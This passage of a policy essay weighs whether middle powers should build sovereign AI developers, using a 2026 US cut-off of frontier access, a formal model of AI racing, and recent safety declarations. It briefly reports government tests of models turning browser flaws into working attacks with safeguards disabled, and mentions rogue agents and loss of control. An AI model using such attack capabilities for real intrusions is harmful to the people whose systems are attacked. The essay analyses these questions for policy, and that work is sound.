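The essay's main precedent is the South Korean steel company POSCO. The World Bank argued in 1969 that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, but by 1981 it was describing POSCO as the world's most efficient producer. POSCO shows that countries can create advantages they don't start with. But it is only one success, and a new steelmaker didn't have to keep up with a frontier whose cost was at least doubling every year.

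Leicht argues against building a fast follower, a developer whose models trail closely behind the best. If Washington cuts off access to the best models and those models are decisive, having the second-best won't help. If access remains open, a country is better off importing the best models and spending its money on using them well. He adds that a cutoff would also make it harder to follow closely.

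This is a strong argument if access is either always closed or always open. In June 2026 access was open, then closed for less than three weeks, then open again, for reasons that few people abroad could have predicted. A fallback is insurance against that sort of interruption. The question is whether a domestic model is worth the premium, given that a state can also store somebody else's open-weight model. Roughly, a domestic model is worth its cost if:

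p(V − U) + B > C

Here p is the fraction of the year without access to frontier AI, V is the value of a year's use of the domestic model during a cut-off, and U is the same value for the best open-weight model that the state trusts. B is the yearly value of benefits that don't depend on a cut-off, such as bargaining power, and C is the yearly cost. If U is at least as large as V, the first term is zero, because the state would use the open-weight model instead.

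A shutdown as long as the one in June would make p about 0.05. Insurance alone can then hardly justify an expensive national developer, so the case for one depends mostly on B or on the fear of a much longer cut-off. It also depends on whether the state trusts Chinese models. A government that is happy to run Kimi K3 has little need for a domestic model of similar quality, but a defence ministry that refuses to use Chinese software may have a much better reason to pay for one.

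Government translation is a good use for a model behind the frontier. The canton of Ticino, which fine-tuned Apertus for its confidential documents, needs good translation and confidentiality much more than it needs the most capable AI. A local system can be valuable for this work even while foreign services are available, contrary to Leicht's general argument, though he accepts that fast followers are useful for such work. However, the canton could have fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model on its own servers. Apertus did better than Llama Scout, but that doesn't show that Switzerland had to train a model from scratch to get this benefit.

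In cyber defence, the answer depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski note that much of the work, such as sorting through system logs and deciding which software to patch first, doesn't need a frontier model. AI-assisted attacks have so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses like default passwords and unpatched systems. A fallback model could help with the routine work and with defending against these attacks.

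Finding serious flaws before an attacker does is much more demanding. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies gave models 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got in turning them into working attacks. The most severe outcome was running code of the attacker's choice, which the most capable closed models achieved on an average of 20 flaws and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same performance.

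These tests measured attacking skills, but defenders need similar skills to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. For this kind of work, Leicht's argument is convincing if a country's adversaries have frontier models. If the adversaries use open-weight models, a fallback of the same quality is much more useful. Woodward and Rogoyski's description of such a capability as "a floor, not parity" seems about right.

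### Negotiated access

The two sides of this dispute agree that middle powers should try to keep importing frontier AI. Before the shutdown, Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, proposed that governments negotiate framework agreements with American developers, to cover both their own use and the terms for domestic companies. He distinguished three risks and suggested a different protection for each:

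- **Higher prices:** keep the ability to switch between developers.
- **Reduced supply**, for example because a developer needs its chips for training: buy from data centres in several countries and build some domestic capacity.
- **A complete cut-off:** run the most sensitive systems on secure national infrastructure, and keep a fast follower such as Mistral available somewhere among close allies.

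A contract with a company can't stop its government from intervening. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers in June and couldn't. Only a commitment from Washington would address that risk, and allies have reason to doubt one. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that within days of the letter, some foreign governments began to question whether they could depend on American AI. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The day after Fable returned, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models.

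The US government has reasons to be a reliable supplier. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement in June because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. But the government imposed the ban despite these interests. Leicht wrote after the shutdown that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI", though he still considers access deals the best politically realistic option.

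Such deals may also limit what else a country can do. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning members against joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", but could not establish whether the department would send it. According to Brookings, the immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a joint project among middle powers. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected in November to an American plan to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact, partly because they feared for their freedom to regulate. A country with a good fallback could more easily refuse such terms, because it would lose less if the talks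 failed.

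## Would more frontier developers make the race more dangerous?

More developers at the frontier would probably make the race more dangerous, but a developer well behind the leaders puts little pressure on them. It could still do harm in other ways, such as releasing a dangerous model or persuading its government to weaken safety rules.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal argument that the number of developers matters. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can get ahead by cutting safety. The winner's project causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise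 succeeds.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards other teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is high, cutting corners gains a team very little.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. It values winning over a rival's win at se, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The two balance when:

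s = μ/(en)

This holds if μ is below en. Otherwise, every team chooses complete safety. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. With five teams, the level of precaution, s, falls to 0.4 and the risk is 60%. The third team adds 33 percentage points to the risk, and each later team adds less than the one before. A sixth would add about seven points.

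The paper also gives formulas for two other cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where everyone's capability is public. For the same values of μ and e, the risks are:

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally increase the risk, but they can reduce it when capabilities are private. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. If μ is high enough, this effect outweighs the extra competition. At μ = 5, for instance, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. But this exception has limited practical importance, because in this comparison it applies only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%.

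Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI development, so these percentages are useful for seeing whether the risk rises or falls, not as forecasts.

### What a distant follower changes

The table assumes that every newcomer draws its capability from the same range as the existing teams, which is clearly untrue of most sovereign AI developers. The case with public capabilities fits them better, since developers' rough ranking is well known from benchmarks, even if companies keep their newest models private.

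In that case the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. Its safety equals that lead divided by e, capped at 1. Suppose the top two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and e is still 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the second team has no reason to cut its safety that far.

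A newcomer with a capability of 0.3 changes nothing, but one at 0.8 cuts the lead to 0.1 and the leader's safety to 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. This example is an inference from the formula, and Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss it. If it is right, a sovereign developer affects the race only once it overtakes the team in second place. The Korean, French and Emirati developers are all well short of that.

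A later model supports part of this conclusion. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, analyses a race between two states in which the one behind may catch up over time. A laggard that is far behind tends to give up. If it is closer, and hostile enough to see its rival's victory as a catastrophe, it may cut corners to win and may push the leader to take more risks too. The paper suggests that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, because there is little enmity between the two countries.

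Most sovereign AI programmes belong to countries on reasonably good terms with the United States, and they are far behind. Both facts put them among the less dangerous laggards. But the paper also finds that when enmity is only moderate, the risk rises if the laggard catches up, so a successful programme in a friendly country could still make the race more dangerous.

In the 2013 model, the race ends when one team wins, and only the winner's safety counts, according to a footnote. The model therefore leaves out the harm a losing team could do by having an accident, losing its model to thieves or helping a customer attack a power grid. These omissions matter a lot for sovereign AI, because most of the harm a distant follower could do is of this kind.

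### Harm from developers that don't win

Whether a model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack depends on what it can do, regardless of how many better models exist. A country that stays two years behind the frontier will have models as capable as today's best in two years. If today's best models are dangerous, more organisations will then have dangerous models, even if the ranking of developers never changes.

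Some critics compare each project to a separate gamble. If each of n projects has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 2%, that is about 4% with two projects and 18% with ten. The calculation applies only to projects capable of causing a catastrophe. The risks are also not really independent, since a later developer can learn from the leaders' safety research and mistakes. Still, a newcomer that copied the leaders' capabilities without their precautions could have a much higher p than the leaders.

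Open-weight releases could spread dangerous capabilities further, and a developer can't recall them. The Korean teams' published models probably help attackers very little for now, because anyone can already download Kimi K3, a much larger model with some hacking ability. National programmes would matter more if China stopped its companies from publishing their best models. A sovereign developer that kept publishing could then become the main source of strong open-weight models, even while some way behind the frontier.

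There is good evidence that dangerous skills reach open-weight models, but not that sovereign programmes have added to the danger so far.

### Weaker rules for a national champion

A company can influence its government without being at the frontier. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT. They proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied against strict rules, and Mistral's advisers included a former French digital minister, Cédric O.

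The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The December deal put binding duties on general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those above a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Developers of these larger models must test for serious risks and report incidents. Open-weight models below the threshold got some exemptions. Training SK Telecom's A.X K1 took about a fifth of the threshold amount, so the heavier duties would not normally apply to a similar European model.

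Less than three months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the talk of European independence had served an American giant. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive and other business leaders called for a two-year pause in the act, though the company also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that month.

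There is clearer evidence for this than for any other way a laggard might make AI more dangerous, since governments tried to weaken a safety law while they had domestic developers to protect. But it is a single case, and the binding rules survived. American companies also lobbied over the act, and the three governments might have worried about regulation slowing growth even without domestic developers such as Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

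### A pause with more parties

An agreement to pause or slow AI development gets harder to reach as more states have to trust one another. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that everyone hold back, and it races only if it believes others will. The remedy is verification, meaning ways to check that no state is running a secret project. The paper is mainly about the United States and China, but its logic suggests why extra parties could be a problem. If a government is 95% confident that each other state will comply, and their choices are independent, it can be about 90% confident that two will both comply but only about 60% confident that ten will all comply.

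A pause, however, would need to bind only the countries able to train a dangerous model, not every country with a sovereign AI programme. That ability depends on compute as much as on developers. The five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi would matter even if the UAE never built a frontier model, because someone else could train one there. Dependence on the United States also makes countries with sovereign programmes easier to bind, since Washington can withhold new chips from a state that breaks the agreement. A programme that did escape American control would be harder to restrain.

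The motives behind sovereign AI could be another obstacle. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarises a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held on 17 June 2026, five days after Washington's order against Anthropic. It reports that debates about sovereignty rarely centre on shared catastrophic risks such as large cyberattacks, engineered diseases or rogue AI agents. Governments worry more about dependence, market concentration and subordination to a foreign power, and many see catastrophic risks as remote.

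The shutdown reinforced this. Washington had acted because of a possibly dangerous capability, but most of the reaction abroad was about the American "kill switch". The memo draws on ongoing research and an expert discussion rather than a survey of governments, so it is moderate evidence about priorities. The memo also suggests that these priorities could change if widely available models begin to cause serious cross-border harm.

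There is little direct evidence that sovereign AI has blocked an agreement. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes international coordination as "close to impossible" under present conditions, and first cites the United States and China, which put national advantage ahead of cooperation. New entrants are hard to blame for a deadlock between the two countries that already lead. But a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a frontier developer would probably find a pause harder to accept, because it would have more to lose.

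### The case for more developers

Fewer developers would also mean more power for those that remain. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Hadshar and Davidson, considers merging all Western work on human-level AI into a single project. They expect this to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could limit a race between several companies and competition sometimes improves safety. For example, rival companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

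Hadshar and Davidson's greatest fear about merging is concentration of power. A single project would have no competitors with the knowledge and incentive to expose its abuses. It would have less reason to sell its best systems to others, and it would probably work very closely with the US government. In the extreme case, a small group could use it to seize permanent control. They conclude that merging is "probably net bad", but stress that they are very uncertain.

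This is a good argument against having only one Western developer, but a weaker one for adding another to the several that exist. A sixth American company might do little to spread power, while a developer in Canada or France could do more because it would answer to a different government. But to act as a check on the leaders, it would need either models good enough for customers to switch to or enough expertise to find problems in other developers' models. Building models that good would require it to be near the frontier, where it would also add most to the race.

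The second may not require a domestic developer. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. Britain gained this influence by testing an American model, which required skilled staff, some compute and the developer's cooperation.

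Expertise and domestic capacity might also help a state bargain for safety. Stanford FSI discusses a deal in which the United States would guarantee access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. Such a deal could tighten standards and make states less interested in having a rival developer. But many countries don't trust American assurances, and the deal seems most workable for those with something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A threat to withhold these may work only once, because the United States will then look for new suppliers.

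### Merging would-be rivals

Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. Countries pursuing sovereign AI could do this by pooling their efforts, if one joint project replaced several national ones. For example, a blueprint from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that a group of countries develop advanced AI together. The members would share the cost, and no single member could easily direct the project for its own purposes.

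But a joint lab that succeeded would still be a new entrant. In the example with public capabilities, two national teams at 0.3 add nothing to the risk. If they merged and reached 0.8, the risk would double from 40% to 80%, even with one team fewer. Pooling reduces racing when the countries would otherwise have reached the frontier separately, but almost none of them would have. A partnership with an existing frontier developer avoids adding a competitor, but it brings back the dependence the countries wanted to escape.

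The same trade-off applies to a more modest proposal, a "third stack" of open-weight models and varied hardware that middle powers would buy and use together. If it relied on models behind the frontier, it would add little to the race. Stanford FSI warns that the stack would be hard to organise, and that the US government might see it as a threat and offer members separate deals to break it up.

### Do states that want sovereignty also cooperate?

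The best recent test is a declaration on AI safety that President Macron brokered at a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies signed first, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

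The signatories promised to:

- develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks
- publish test results that aren't sensitive in a standard format
- share information about serious incidents and warning signs
- give whistleblowers secure channels to governments

Developers also committed to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. For open-weight models, they only acknowledged the risk that users will remove safeguards and said it was important to address it.

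Several of the strongest advocates of sovereign AI were therefore willing to cooperate on safety. Macron and Canada's Mark Carney, who had both criticised dependence on the United States since the June shutdown, signed the declaration. So did Mistral, which had lobbied against binding rules three years earlier. Three weeks later, France helped launch the European Future AI Initiative, which nothing in the declaration discouraged.

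But the commitments are mostly about information. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The declaration asks developers to follow standards that national authorities set or recognise, so each government keeps control of its own rules. The Dutch version, unlike the earlier Canadian one, lists verification among the areas that need urgent results, but neither explains how countries would check on one another.

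The United States didn't sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and South Korea, which all have large sovereign AI programmes, were also missing from the Dutch list of signatories.

Other attempts at coordination have been just as uneven. In September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed. France also initially opposed EU membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, which the EU joined in late June. Brookings argues that middle powers fall back on frameworks run from Washington, such as Pax Silica, when they haven't built their own.

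Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and urges Britain to help. The Paris declaration fits that view. Agreement among middle powers can improve testing and reporting, but it can't slow a race between American and Chinese companies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, and acknowledges that Britain would need support from both Washington and Beijing.
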